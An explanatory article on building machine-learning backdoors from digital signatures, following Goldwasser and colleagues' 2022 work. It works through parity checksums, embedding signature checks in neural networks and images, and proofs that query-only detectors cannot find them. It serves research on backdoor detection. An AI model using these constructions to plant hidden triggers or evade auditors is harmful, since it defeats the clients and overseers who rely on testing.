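# Backdoors in classifiers built from digital signatures and undetectable by queries

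## Classifiers, backdoors and digital signatures

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who holds a secret change the model's output, while the model behaves normally for everybody else. The risk arises whenever one party trains a model and another relies on it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how to build a backdoor from a digital signature, the cryptographic tool that lets a computer check who issued a software update. They proved that no efficient test can detect this backdoor by feeding inputs to the model and reading its outputs.

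The paper's opening example is a bank that wants a program to approve or reject loan applications based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank is the client, which orders the model and later uses or tests it. It hires an outside company, called Snoogle in the paper, as the trainer. The bank tests the finished program on applications it had kept back, finds it as accurate as promised, and starts using it. Snoogle then quietly sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which changes a few bits of a customer's profile so that the bank's program approves it. The changes might be in the last digits of the loan amount, since a request for 20,013 looks no stranger to the bank's staff than one for 20,000.

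### Classifiers and rare inputs

The bank's program is a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. When there are two labels, mathematicians usually write them as +1 and −1, and they treat the input as a list of d numbers. A training algorithm produces the function from labelled examples, drawn from the population of cases that the client cares about, and the function should then label new cases correctly. In a neural network, training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between many simple units, until the outputs fit the examples. This takes expertise and a great deal of computing power, and Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* gives the lack of either as a reason to outsource training.

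Testing on held-out data, meaning examples that the trainer never saw, is a sound way to measure average accuracy, but it can miss rare failures. Suppose a classifier misbehaves on one application in a billion and the bank tests it on 10,000 applications drawn at random. The chance of finding a bad case is at most 10,000 in a billion, or 1 in 100,000. Customers of the profile-cleaning service submit these rare applications on purpose, so the classifier's average accuracy on ordinary applications doesn't show how it will treat theirs.

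Classifiers from honest trainers also fail on rare inputs. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change the classifier's answer, although the correct answer stays the same. In the best-known case, image classification, the altered picture can look identical to the original. Part of the cause is geometric. In a space of d dimensions, a random point tends to lie within roughly √d of the boundary between the two labels, whatever the classifier, so a change of about that size can switch its label.

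A backdoored input resembles an adversarial example, since both are slightly altered inputs whose labels change. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, compare adversarial examples to bugs in a model that nobody tampered with, whereas a trainer inserts a backdoor deliberately. Anyone can search for adversarial examples, and the trainer has no special advantage, but making a backdoored input requires the backdoor key. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the alteration can be much smaller with a backdoor. For an input of d numbers, it can be about d^ε for some small ε, compared with √d for natural adversarial examples. If d is 10,000, √d is 100, while d^¼ is 10. A trainer can also plant a backdoor when honest training would have produced a classifier with no adversarial examples, so better methods for removing natural adversarial examples do not remove backdoors.

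### What the detector sees

Whether the bank could find the backdoor depends on its access to the model. With black-box access, a detector (the client, an auditor, or a program either of them runs) can only submit inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the detector has the full description of the model, including its architecture and weights, and can run any analysis that a computer can finish in reasonable time.

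In research on undetectable backdoors, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the detector's access to the model. Elsewhere in machine-learning security they usually describe the attacker's access, and Gu and colleagues use "black-box" in that older sense when they mention attackers who find adversarial examples through queries alone. Readers who assume the older sense will mistake the weaker result for the stronger one. Queries cannot reveal a black-box undetectable backdoor. White-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee because inspecting the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor either. The trainer built the model and knows its contents in both cases.

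The two kinds of access suit two kinds of client. A company with no machine-learning staff hands over its data, lets the trainer design the model, and tests the result. Quanta Magazine contrasts it with a company that knows exactly which model it wants and lacks only the computers to train it. That company can prescribe the architecture and examine the finished model closely. The signature backdoor threatens the first company. Someone who inspected the model's internals might well notice the signature check, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise it in their basic version.

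### From poisoned data to a proof

Researchers had built backdoors for years before anyone proved one undetectable. In the scenario that Gu and colleagues studied in 2017, a user sends a trainer the specification of a neural network, receives the trained weights, and accepts them only if accuracy on held-out data reaches a target. The malicious trainer poisons the training set by adding wrongly labeled images that carry a chosen mark, the trigger, so the network learns to misclassify images with that mark. One of their networks, trained to read US street signs, classified a stop sign with a special sticker as a speed-limit sign. Accuracy on unmarked images fell by less than 1%. After being retrained for Swedish signs, the network still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger appeared.

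Gu and colleagues also sketched a simpler design, in which a second network runs beside the first, detects only the trigger, and overrides the output when the trigger is present. They did not use it because the user normally fixes the architecture, so the trainer cannot add parts. The signature backdoor uses the same design with a signature check in place of the second network, and it works against clients who accept whatever architecture the trainer delivers.

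Defences soon appeared, among them "spectral signatures", a test (unrelated to digital signatures) for statistical traces that poisoned examples leave in a network's internal activity. New attacks then got past the defences. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes this period as a repeating cycle in which neither side offered a formal guarantee. Attacks were called undetectable because existing detectors missed them, so a better detector could prove the claim wrong. Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin, for example, altered a network's weights by hand instead of poisoning its data, and reported that their backdoors introduced no artifacts. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, they did not define what would count as an artifact, and their evidence was that existing defences missed the backdoors. Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote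 the 2022 paper with three others, told Quanta Magazine that such methods reminded him of "the 1950s and 1960s in cryptography", when people built systems that worked but had no theory of why.

The 2022 paper introduced the theory. It defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient detector, including any not yet invented, can tell backdoored classifiers from clean ones (those that the honest training procedure returns) with more than a negligible advantage. The proof shows that a successful detector would also break the cryptography by solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) traces the line of research on cryptographically undetectable backdoors to the 2022 paper.

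An attacker cannot install a signature-based backdoor through poisoned labels alone. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if a trigger condition reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, then the training run has learned the condition from those examples. A defender with white-box access and equally many labelled examples can rerun the procedure and learn it too, so the attacker cannot use this method to install a condition that is too hard for the defender to learn. An attacker who wants a lasting advantage over the defender therefore has to put the secret into the model another way, such as by writing the signature check into it directly.

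### Signing and checking

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the idea of a digital signature in the 1970s. Each user has a secret key for making signatures and a public key for checking them. Having the public key does not help anyone to sign. A signature is a string of bits that depends on both the message and the secret key, so nobody can reuse it on a different document, as they could with an ink signature.

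Formally, a signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms:

- Gen(1ⁿ) → (sk, vk). Key generation takes a security parameter n, which governs the length of keys and signatures, and returns a signing key sk and a verification key vk. It has to use randomness, since otherwise anybody could run it and obtain the same signing key.
- Sign(sk, m) → σ. Signing takes the signing key and a message m and returns a signature σ. It may use randomness as well, in which case one message can have many valid signatures.
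- Verify(vk, m, σ) → accept or reject. Verification uses no secret and no randomness.

These algorithms are useful only if outsiders cannot forge signatures. In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) defined what this means and ranked the ways to break a scheme. The most severe is a total break, in which the forger computes the secret key. The least severe is existential forgery, in which the forger produces a valid signature on some new message but has no control over which message it is. The message may be gibberish, and they note that the forgery may be only a minor nuisance to the signer. It would be much more serious for a hidden signature check, because any valid pair of message and signature, even a gibberish one, triggers the check and so gives the detector an input on which the backdoored classifier can differ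 from the clean one.

They also ranked forgers by how much each gets to see, and chose to defend against the best-informed kind. Their example of a signer is a notary public, who must sign almost any document people bring. A forger might bring documents chosen to make a later forgery easier, and this works against some schemes. In the plain form of RSA, a widely known scheme, the signature on a product of two messages equals the product of their signatures. A forger who gets the signer to sign 2 and 3 can multiply the two signatures to get a valid signature on 6.

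Modern definitions express unforgeability as a game between a challenger and a forger. In the version given by Boneh, Shen and Waters in *Strongly Unforgeable Signatures Based on Computational Diffie-Hellman*, the challenger runs Gen, gives the verification key to the forger and keeps the signing key. The forger requests signatures on messages m₁, …, m_q one at a time, and may choose each message based on the previous answers. The forger then submits a pair (m\*, σ\*) and wins if Verify accepts it and m\* was not among the requested messages. The scheme is unforgeable if every efficient forger wins with only negligible probability.

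Under strong unforgeability, the forger also wins by producing a new signature on a previously signed message, as long as the exact pair (m\*, σ\*) did not come from the challenger. This makes the game easier to win, so a scheme that still withstands every efficient forger gives a stronger guarantee. Some schemes meet the weaker definition but not this one. Boneh and colleagues start from one of them, an earlier scheme by Waters, in which anyone can use one signature on a message to derive many others on the same message. *EUF-CMA and SUF-CMA*, a page on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, names ECDSA as a scheme with a similar weakness and adds that this caused many problems in Bitcoin. The difference matters for backdoors because an observer who could turn one valid signature into another could also turn one backdoored input into another.

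### Negligible chances and one-way functions

No scheme can reduce the forger's chance of success to zero, because a blind guess might be right. Cryptographers instead require the chance to be negligible, meaning smaller than one over any polynomial in the security parameter n once n is large enough. An algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The table compares a non-negligible chance, 1/n⁵, with a negligible one, the 1/2ⁿ chance of guessing an n-bit key in one try.

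| n | 1/n⁵ | 1/2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 23 | 1 in 6.4 million | 1 in 8.4 million |
| 64 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 128 | 1 in 34 billion | 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

The guess has better odds at n = 10 but worse odds for every n from 23 onwards, which is why the definition needs the words "once n is large enough". *What Qualifies as "Negligible" Success Probability?*, by Mike Rosulek on LibreTexts, compares a chance of 1 in 2²⁰ to a royal flush in five-card poker and 1 in 2⁴⁰ to two royal flushes in a row.

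The definition sets the threshold at polynomials because a forger can repeat an attack. A forger who tries n⁶ times still counts as efficient, and at n = 128 that means about 4.4 trillion attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/n⁵, the forger can expect 128 successes, whereas with probability 1/2ⁿ the chance of even one success is below 1 in 10²⁵. However, the definition concerns growing n, so it does not by itself show that any particular key length is secure.

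Strongly unforgeable schemes exist if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given its output for a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the factors. Moni Naor and Moti Yung showed that a certain kind of hash function, a function that compresses long messages into short strings, is enough to build secure signatures. Rompel, in *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures*, then constructed such hash functions from any one-way function. Katz and Koo (2005), in *On Constructing Universal One-Way Hash Functions from Arbitrary One-Way Functions*, noted that nobody had published a complete proof of Rompel's construction, and set out to provide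 one.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If it could, every efficiently computable function would be easy to invert, and there would be no unforgeable signatures to build a backdoor from. The question was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) wrote in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that a solution could put everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets at risk.

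## How the signature check is attached to a classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. A malicious trainer runs Backdoor once, instead of training the classifier honestly. The trainer or a paying customer later runs Activate on each input whose label they want to change.

- Backdoor(1ⁿ) → (h̃, bk). This algorithm draws labelled examples, as honest training does, and takes the security parameter n. It returns a backdoored classifier h̃ and a backdoor key bk.
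- Activate(x; bk) → x′. This algorithm takes an input x and the key. It returns an input x′ that lies within a distance γ of x and gets the opposite label, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

Both algorithms must be efficient and may use randomness. The definition does not specify how to measure distance. The useful measures here are the number of coordinates that change, the Euclidean distance, and the largest change in any single coordinate. A backdoor may work only on some set S of inputs, but the two constructions below work on every input.

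Some classifiers output a number between −1 and +1 instead of a label. For these, Activate also takes a target label ŷ, either +1 or −1, and the classifier's output on x′ must be within a margin β of ŷ. This version suits Snoogle's customers, who want an approval regardless of what the bank's program would otherwise output.

The definition does not require secrecy. A loan program that approved every application for an amount ending in 13 would have a backdoor in this sense, with S as the set of applications it would otherwise reject, and anyone who noticed the pattern could use it. Undetectability is a separate condition that the trainer must also meet. The key may contain a full copy of h̃, so Activate can compute the current label of x before changing anything.

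### A warm-up with parities

The paper's simplest construction uses no cryptography. The trainer attaches a checksum, a short calculation whose result must match a stored value, to a finished classifier h. This checksum uses parity, which is 1 if a list of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number.

Each of the d coordinates of the input supplies one bit, sgn(xⱼ), which is 1 if the coordinate is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative. The trainer divides the coordinates into n blocks I₁, …, Iₙ of nearly equal size and draws a random target vector v with one bit per block. An input passes the check, written s(x) = 1, if every block has the parity that v prescribes:

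s(x) = 1 exactly when ⊕_{j ∈ Iᵢ} sgn(xⱼ) = vᵢ for every i from 1 to n,

where ⊕ stands for the parity of the listed bits. The trainer also picks one coordinate, x_out, to carry the answer that the attacker wants. The backdoored classifier outputs h(x) when s(x) = 0 and the sign of x_out when s(x) = 1.

Ordinary inputs almost never pass. For any fixed input, the parity of each block matches its randomly drawn bit of v with probability ½. The n bits are independent, so all of them match with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Someone who knows v and the blocks can make any input pass by flipping the sign of one coordinate in each block that has the wrong parity, since each flip reverses that block's parity.

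A case with 12 bits in three blocks of four is small enough to work by hand. Let v be 011, let x_out be the last coordinate, and let the signs of the input be

1011 0110 0001.

The blocks contain three ones, two ones and a single one, so their parities are 1, 0 and 1. The target is 0, 1 and 1. The first two blocks fail, and h̃ gives the same answer as h, say +1. An attacker who wants −1 takes three steps:

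1. Make x_out negative. The last bit changes from 1 to 0, which spoils the parity of the third block.
2. Repair the third block by flipping one of its other bits. Flipping the first turns the block into 1000, with parity 1.
3. Flip one bit in each of the other two blocks. The first becomes 0011, with parity 0, and the second becomes 1110, with parity 1.

The result is 0011 1110 1000. It passes the check, and because x_out is now negative, h̃ outputs −1. The attacker changed four bits. This is the maximum of n + 1, because the procedure changes one bit for x_out and makes at most one repair per block.

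With only three blocks, 512 of the 4,096 possible strings, or one in eight, pass by accident, and the bank would soon notice. For inputs with many more than 2,048 coordinates, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a value such as n = 2,048 blocks, which reduces the chance of an accidental pass to about 1 in 10⁶¹⁶.

Their theorem on this construction also shows that Activate changes only the signs of coordinates, never their magnitudes. The change can still be large, since a coordinate that goes from 0.9 to −0.9 moves by 1.8. But flipping the sign of any coordinate in a block can repair the block's parity, so the attacker can choose the one nearest zero.

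The checksum can't be kept secret for long. The vector v is in the network, so anyone who finds the check by reading the weights can use it. Backdoored inputs also reveal the check. The altered input above has block parities 0, 1 and 1, which are the entries of v, so an observer who knows the blocks needs only that one example. Without knowing the blocks, an observer would need more examples, but the sign bits of every backdoored input satisfy the same n linear equations, and linear algebra can recover those equations from a large and varied enough collection. A group of Snoogle's customers could compare their cleaned profiles, work out the rule, and sell the service themselves.

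### From checksum to signature

The classifier uses v to check inputs, but an attacker who has v can also make inputs that pass. A signature scheme separates these tasks, because the verification key vk only checks signatures and making them requires the signing key sk. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore keep the design of the warm-up but replace the parity check with Verify.

In Backdoor, the trainer honestly trains a clean classifier h, runs Gen to get a key pair (sk, vk), and builds a classifier h̃ that contains h and vk. The trainer keeps sk as the backdoor key. This works with any training procedure, and a trainer who already has a finished h doesn't need the training data.

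Suppose for now that inputs are strings of d bits and that signatures are n bits long, with d larger than n + 1. The trainer splits every input into three parts, x = (w, y, σ). The last n bits are σ, the single bit before them is y, and all the rest is w. The backdoored classifier is then

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts,

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The paper uses the letter y both for this bit and for the label that results. Here y always means the bit, and the label is ŷ = (−1)^y, so y = 0 gives +1 and y = 1 gives −1. (In the checksum it was the other way round, with a sign bit of 1 standing for +1.)

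On an ordinary input, the last n + 1 bits are just data, such as the low-order digits of some measurements, and h uses them like any other part of the input. Verify runs on the same bits as if they were a signature and rejects them, so the output is h(x). To change the label of an input, Activate does the following:

1. It keeps w and sets y to the bit for the label that the attacker wants.
2. It computes σ = Sign(sk, w‖y), where ‖ means joining two strings end to end.
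3. It returns x′ = (w, y, σ), discarding whatever the last n + 1 bits held before.

Verify accepts x′ because σ is a signature on exactly the message w‖y, so h̃ outputs ŷ. An attacker who wants to flip the current label first computes h̃(x) and then picks y accordingly.

The signed message covers the whole input except the signature, so a signature from one loan application works on another only if the two match in every bit of w and y. Each input needs its own signature, and backdoored inputs share no visible mark, unlike in the earlier attacks with poisoned data, where one sticker worked on any stop sign. Signing y along with w also stops anyone from reversing a backdoored input's label by flipping the single bit y, and the proof about copying relies on this.

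The distance between x and x′ follows from counting. The two inputs agree on all of w, so they differ in at most n + 1 positions. A position where one has a 0 and the other a 1 adds (1 − 0)² = 1 to the squared Euclidean distance. Hence

‖x − x′‖² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² ≤ n + 1, and so ‖x − x′‖ ≤ √(n + 1).

This bound is γ in the definition, and β is 0 because the output equals ŷ exactly. The bound depends on the signature's length and not on the input's size. If the trainer lets n grow like d^(2ε), the distance grows like d^ε, the rate given earlier. For d = 10,000 and ε = ¼, that would require a signature of only 100 bits. A more realistic 512-bit signature gives √513, or about 22.6, which is well below the √d of natural adversarial examples.

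Many classifiers take real numbers instead of bits. Goldwasser and colleagues mention two ways to adapt the construction to them. The sign of a coordinate can carry one bit of the signature, as in the checksum, or an entire coordinate can encode part of it.

### The check as part of a neural network

So far h̃ is a program with an "if" statement. A client who ordered a neural network expects layers of units and weights, so the trainer has to express both the signature check and the "if" in that form.

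The proof uses threshold units, also called perceptrons. Such a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. A single unit can act as any of the basic gates of Boolean logic:

| Gate | Weights | Threshold | Outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| p AND q | 1, 1 | 2 | both bits are 1 |
| p OR q | 1, 1 | 1 | at least one bit is 1 |
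| NOT p | −1 | 0 | p is 0 |
| Repeat p | 1 | 1 | p is 1 |

Combinations of AND, OR and NOT can compute any function from bits to bits. The parity of two bits, for example, takes three units. An OR unit and an AND unit in the same layer each take the two bits as input. A third unit combines their outputs with weights 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1, so it outputs 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. The Repeat gate copies a bit from one layer to the next, so the network can carry y from the input to the final layer.

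Verify uses no randomness and works on a fixed number of bits, so it can be written as a circuit of logic gates. If each gate has a fixed number of inputs, the circuit can be converted into a network of threshold units with the same number of layers. The trainer places this network beside h. Both receive the full input, and the new network outputs a bit s, which is 1 if the signature is valid.

A selector then passes on one of two answers. Engineers call this component a multiplexer. Write a for the label from h and r for the label that the attacker chose, both as bits with 1 standing for +1. The selector computes

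(s AND r) OR ((NOT s) AND a).

Three threshold units are enough. The first takes s and r with weights 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2. The second takes s and a with weights −1 and 1 and a threshold of 1. The third computes the OR of the first two. When s is 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs a, so the final output is a, the clean classifier's answer. When s is 1, the second unit cannot reach its threshold and the first outputs r, so the final output is r.

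Depth is a harder problem. Verification algorithms take many steps in sequence, so a direct translation could have far more layers than h, which would slow the model down and look odd. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by modifying the signature scheme so that a signature is a transcript of Verify running on the message and the original signature, including the value of every gate.

The classifier can now check all the steps at once instead of carrying them out one after another. It tests whether each recorded value follows from the recorded values that feed into it, and whether the final value is "accept". Each test involves only a few bits. A single AND unit, with all weights 1 and a threshold equal to the number of tests, combines the results. The check therefore has a constant depth c, however long the original algorithm took. If the clean network has D layers, the backdoored one has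 max(c, D).

The selector doesn't need extra layers. Suppose the last unit of h outputs 1 when a weighted sum reaches its threshold. The trainer can give that unit two more inputs: "s AND r" with a weight of +M, and "s AND (NOT r)" with a weight of −M, where M exceeds any possible gap between the original sum and the threshold. If the signature is invalid, both extra inputs are 0 and the unit behaves as before. If it is valid, one of them is 1, which makes the unit output r.

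The shallow version needs a larger input. A transcript has a bit for every gate in the verification circuit, so it is much longer than the original signature, and its length now counts as n in the bound of n + 1 changed coordinates. The theorem therefore requires a "sufficiently large" input dimension. With a practical signature scheme, the transcript would be far too long to fit in a small picture.

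The paper's appendix has a more economical design, which uses a scheme by Cash, Hofheinz, Kiltz and Peikert. Forging a signature there would require finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. What makes it convenient is that a signature is valid if it satisfies a list of linear equations modulo some number q, in which the unknowns are products of one message bit and one signature bit. Four layers can check this:

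1. AND units multiply every message bit by every signature bit.
2. For each equation, a unit adds up the products with weights taken from vk and subtracts the required value. It then applies sin(πz/q) to the result z. The sine is 0 exactly when z is a multiple of q, which is when the equation holds.
3. Threshold units output 1 for each sine that is close enough to 0.
4. One AND unit combines the results.

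The check can safely accept values close to 0, because forgers cannot find even approximate solutions to the equations. Attaching the check to a network of D layers gives a combined network of depth max(4, D). Goldwasser and colleagues think that such a network would look more like a naturally trained one, but they could not prove that its backdoor would escape detection by someone who reads the weights.

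### Fitting a signature into a picture

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, implemented the design for image classifiers without converting the signature check into threshold units. A decoder extracts a message and a signature from fixed positions in the picture, a verifier checks them, and a multiplexer replaces the network's output if the signature is valid. Their message is a short text together with the picture's true label, whereas the 2022 construction uses the entire rest of the input. The shorter message provides somewhat less protection because a text and its signature remain valid when someone copies both into another picture. The calculation below therefore uses their picture sizes but the message from the 2022 construction.

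A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, stored in eight bits, and flipping the lowest bit changes the value by 1. The attacker could use Ed25519 as the signature scheme. Its signatures are 64 bytes, or 512 bits, long according to Josefsson's specification for the Internet Research Task Force. The attacker writes the signature into the lowest bits of 512 values and puts y into the lowest bit of one more. The picture has 24,576 bits, so w consists of the remaining 24,063, including the seven upper bits of every value that carries a bit of the signature.

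About half of the signature bits will agree with what was there already, so on average 256 of the values change. On a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, each change has size 1/255. The average distance is therefore about

√256 × 1/255 = 16/255 ≈ 0.063.

Even if all 513 bits changed, the distance would be only 0.089, compared with √3,072, or about 55.4, between an all-black picture and an all-white one. No value moves by more than 0.4% of its range, and five-sixths of the values can't change at all. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast such changes with attacks that alter very few coordinates by large amounts, which can make the change easy to see.

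A large enough quantum computer, if anyone built one, could forge Ed25519 signatures. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* specifies ML-DSA, a scheme meant to withstand such computers. NIST also intends it to be strongly unforgeable, as the backdoor theorem requires. Its shortest signatures are 2,420 bytes, or 19,360 bits, which is more than six times what the 3,072 lowest bits of the small picture can hold. To make room, the attacker would have to overwrite more than six of the eight bits in every value, leaving almost nothing of the picture. The two stronger versions of ML-DSA have signatures of 3,309 and 4,627 bytes, longer than the entire 3,072-byte picture.

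The next table compares the two schemes at both picture sizes that Ngo and colleagues used. The larger is 224 × 224 pixels, with 150,528 values.

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA, shortest version |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 512 bits | 19,360 bits |
| Verification key | 32 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| Share of lowest bits needed, 32 × 32 picture | 17% | 630% (does not fit) |
| Share of lowest bits needed, 224 × 224 picture | 0.3% | 13% |
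| Average distance where it fits | 0.063 | 0.39 |

The verification key is stored in the classifier, so it takes up no room in the picture. Ngo and colleagues tested Dilithium2, the scheme NIST developed into this version of ML-DSA, and embedded its signatures only in the larger pictures.

The bank's loan form has much less room for a signature than either picture. A 512-bit signature holds as much information as 154 decimal digits, but a loan amount has only two or three final digits that could be changed inconspicuously. Snoogle could use this construction only if the bank's program also accepted a much longer input, such as a scanned document or a page of free text.

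## Why queries cannot find the backdoor

An auditor with black-box access to the bank's program can submit any applications, choosing each one based on the earlier answers, and then judges the program "backdoored" or "clean". An auditor who always answers "backdoored" catches every dishonest trainer but also accuses every honest one. An auditor's success is therefore measured as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, and Goldwasser and colleagues define black-box undetectability as a limit on this difference.

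Write A for the detector and let an output of 1 mean "backdoored". A^h stands for a run in which A can query the clean classifier, and A^h̃ for a run with the backdoored one. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every efficient A and every population of labelled examples,

|Pr[A^h̃(1ⁿ) = 1] − Pr[A^h(1ⁿ) = 1]| is negligible in n.

The probabilities are over the random choices in training, key generation and A itself. "Every efficient A" includes detectors written by people who know the full Backdoor algorithm, so the trainer can't rely on keeping the method secret and hides only the randomly chosen key. A program that approves every loan amount ending in 13 fails the definition because one possible detector tests amounts ending in 13.

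The same paper defines a weaker version, statistic-access undetectability, for detectors that see only averages. Let q be a function that scores the classifier's output against the true label, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For every q in some agreed family, the population averages of q(h̃(X), Y) and q(h(X), Y) must differ by at most ε. A client who receives only an accuracy figure has this kind of access. Suppose a trainer plants a backdoor that is triggered only by an absurd application, a loan of one cent to a 150-year-old. No average over real customers would reveal it, but a detector that can choose its own queries could submit that application.

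### The proof

Goldwasser and colleagues prove black-box undetectability in a few lines, which we can expand into two steps. The first step compares a run of A on the clean classifier h with a run on the backdoored classifier h̃. Backdoor trains h exactly as the honest procedure does and picks the keys separately, so we can draw one h and one key pair, and give A the same random choices in both runs.

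A's opening query is the same in both runs. If it contains no valid signature, h̃ answers h(x), so A receives the same answer in both runs and goes on to make the same second query. The runs can diverge only after a query (w, y, σ) for which Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts. Let E be the event that A makes such a query. Without E, both runs end in the same verdict, and therefore

|Pr[A^h̃(1ⁿ) = 1] − Pr[A^h(1ⁿ) = 1]| ≤ Pr[E].

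This reasoning holds even if A adapts its queries to earlier answers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* describes adaptive querying as a more demanding test, but its experiments used fixed sets of inputs.

The second step shows that Pr[E] is negligible, because A could otherwise serve as part of a forger. The forger F receives vk and proceeds as follows:

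1. It trains a clean classifier h with the honest procedure.
2. It runs A and checks each query with Verify.
3. If the query fails the check, F answers it with h and lets A continue.
4. If the query (w, y, σ) passes, F stops and outputs the message w‖y with the signature σ.

F doesn't need the signing key, because h gives the right answers until F stops. F succeeds exactly when E occurs, so its chance of success is Pr[E]. If A is efficient, F is too, because it adds only one training run, plus one verification per query. Every efficient forger has a negligible chance of success against an unforgeable scheme, so Pr[E] is negligible, and so is A's advantage.

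F never requests a sample signature, so this part of the theorem needs security only against forgers who have just the verification key. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest rank these forgers as the least informed. The proof about copying will need stronger security.

The scheme must still rule out existential forgery, because F has no control over which message A submits. Plain RSA, for example, allows such forgeries. Its verification key is a pair of numbers, e and N, and a signature σ on a message m is valid if σ^e leaves the remainder m when divided by N. So 0 is a valid signature on 0, and 1 is a valid signature on 1, under every key. A detector could submit the two inputs that encode these pairs. Both inputs are almost entirely zeros, and they differ only in y and in the last bit of σ, so most clean classifiers would give them the same label. The backdoored classifier would always label one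 +1 and the other −1. RSA signatures used in practice hash the message first, which removes these two pairs.

### A century of queries

A detector that makes a billion queries a second for a century makes about 3 × 10¹⁸ queries, or about 2⁶¹. A signature scheme has 128-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and Ed25519 is designed for roughly this level. If the chance of a forgery grows in proportion to the number of steps, and each query counts as one step, then the detector succeeds with probability of about 2⁶¹/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁷, or less than 1 in 10²⁰.

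A query takes more than one step, since F has to run both the classifier and Verify. At a million steps per query, the total is about 2⁸¹ and the bound rises to 2⁻⁴⁷, or about 1 in 10¹⁴, which is still far too small to matter. The figure of 128 bits is based on known attacks, though, and nobody has proved that a faster one doesn't exist.

This bound allows the detector more than black-box access gives it, because F knows vk and the detector doesn't. If the detector can only make queries, the trainer doesn't need a signature scheme, and the parity check from the warm-up is enough. Until a query passes that check, every answer comes from h, which doesn't depend on the secret vector v. The queries are therefore also independent of v, and each one passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. After q queries, the detector's advantage is at most q/2ⁿ. With 2,048 blocks, this limit is 2⁻¹⁹⁸⁷ after a century of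 queries.

The calculation for the parity check doesn't assume that any problem is hard to solve, so it holds even if the detector has unlimited computing power between queries. Such power doesn't help against signatures either. No fixed pair of message and signature can be valid under more than a negligible share of keys, since otherwise a forger with that pair built in could submit it. A detector that doesn't know the key can therefore only guess, however much it computes. Unlike the parity check, the signature also protects against people who have read the network or seen backdoored inputs.

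For the same reason, the backdoor barely changes accuracy on held-out data. The classifiers h and h̃ differ on a held-out example only if it happens to carry a valid signature. If a noticeable share of the population did, a forger could draw examples until one verified. Because signatures are hard to forge, that share must be negligible, and the error rates of h and h̃ differ by at most that share.

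Other figures that the bank calculates from old applications, including approval rates by age and error rates by income, will almost certainly match too. This holds for data that the bank collected independently of the key, but applications that arrive after Snoogle starts selling its service may well contain valid signatures.

### Finding the check without being able to trigger it

"Nobody can find the backdoor" can mean two things, and only one of them depends on restricting the detector to queries.

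Saying that queries cannot find the backdoor can mean that nobody without the signing key can find an input on which h and h̃ differ, even with the full description of h̃, including the verification key. The forger F has both h and vk, so it can assemble h̃ and give its full description to any algorithm that is supposed to find such inputs. Any input on which the classifiers differ contains a valid signature, so the algorithm would have produced a forgery.

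"Undetectable" can also mean that nobody can tell whether a backdoor exists, but this holds only for people limited to queries. Someone who reads the network can look for a verification circuit and a stored key, and can recognise them without forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the model's description may reveal this backdoor.

Suppose one of the bank's engineers opens the program and finds the check. The engineer knows that triggering inputs exist, because Sign would produce one for every choice of w and y, but can't construct an application that demonstrates the fault, so the evidence against Snoogle is the circuit itself.

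### What query-based detectors search for

Researchers often score detectors with Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored models caught minus the share of clean models wrongly flagged. The definition of undetectability limits this difference, so against the signature backdoor, every efficient detector that uses only queries has a J within a negligible distance of 0, the score of random guessing. Published detectors do far better on other backdoors because their assumptions about triggers hold for those backdoors.

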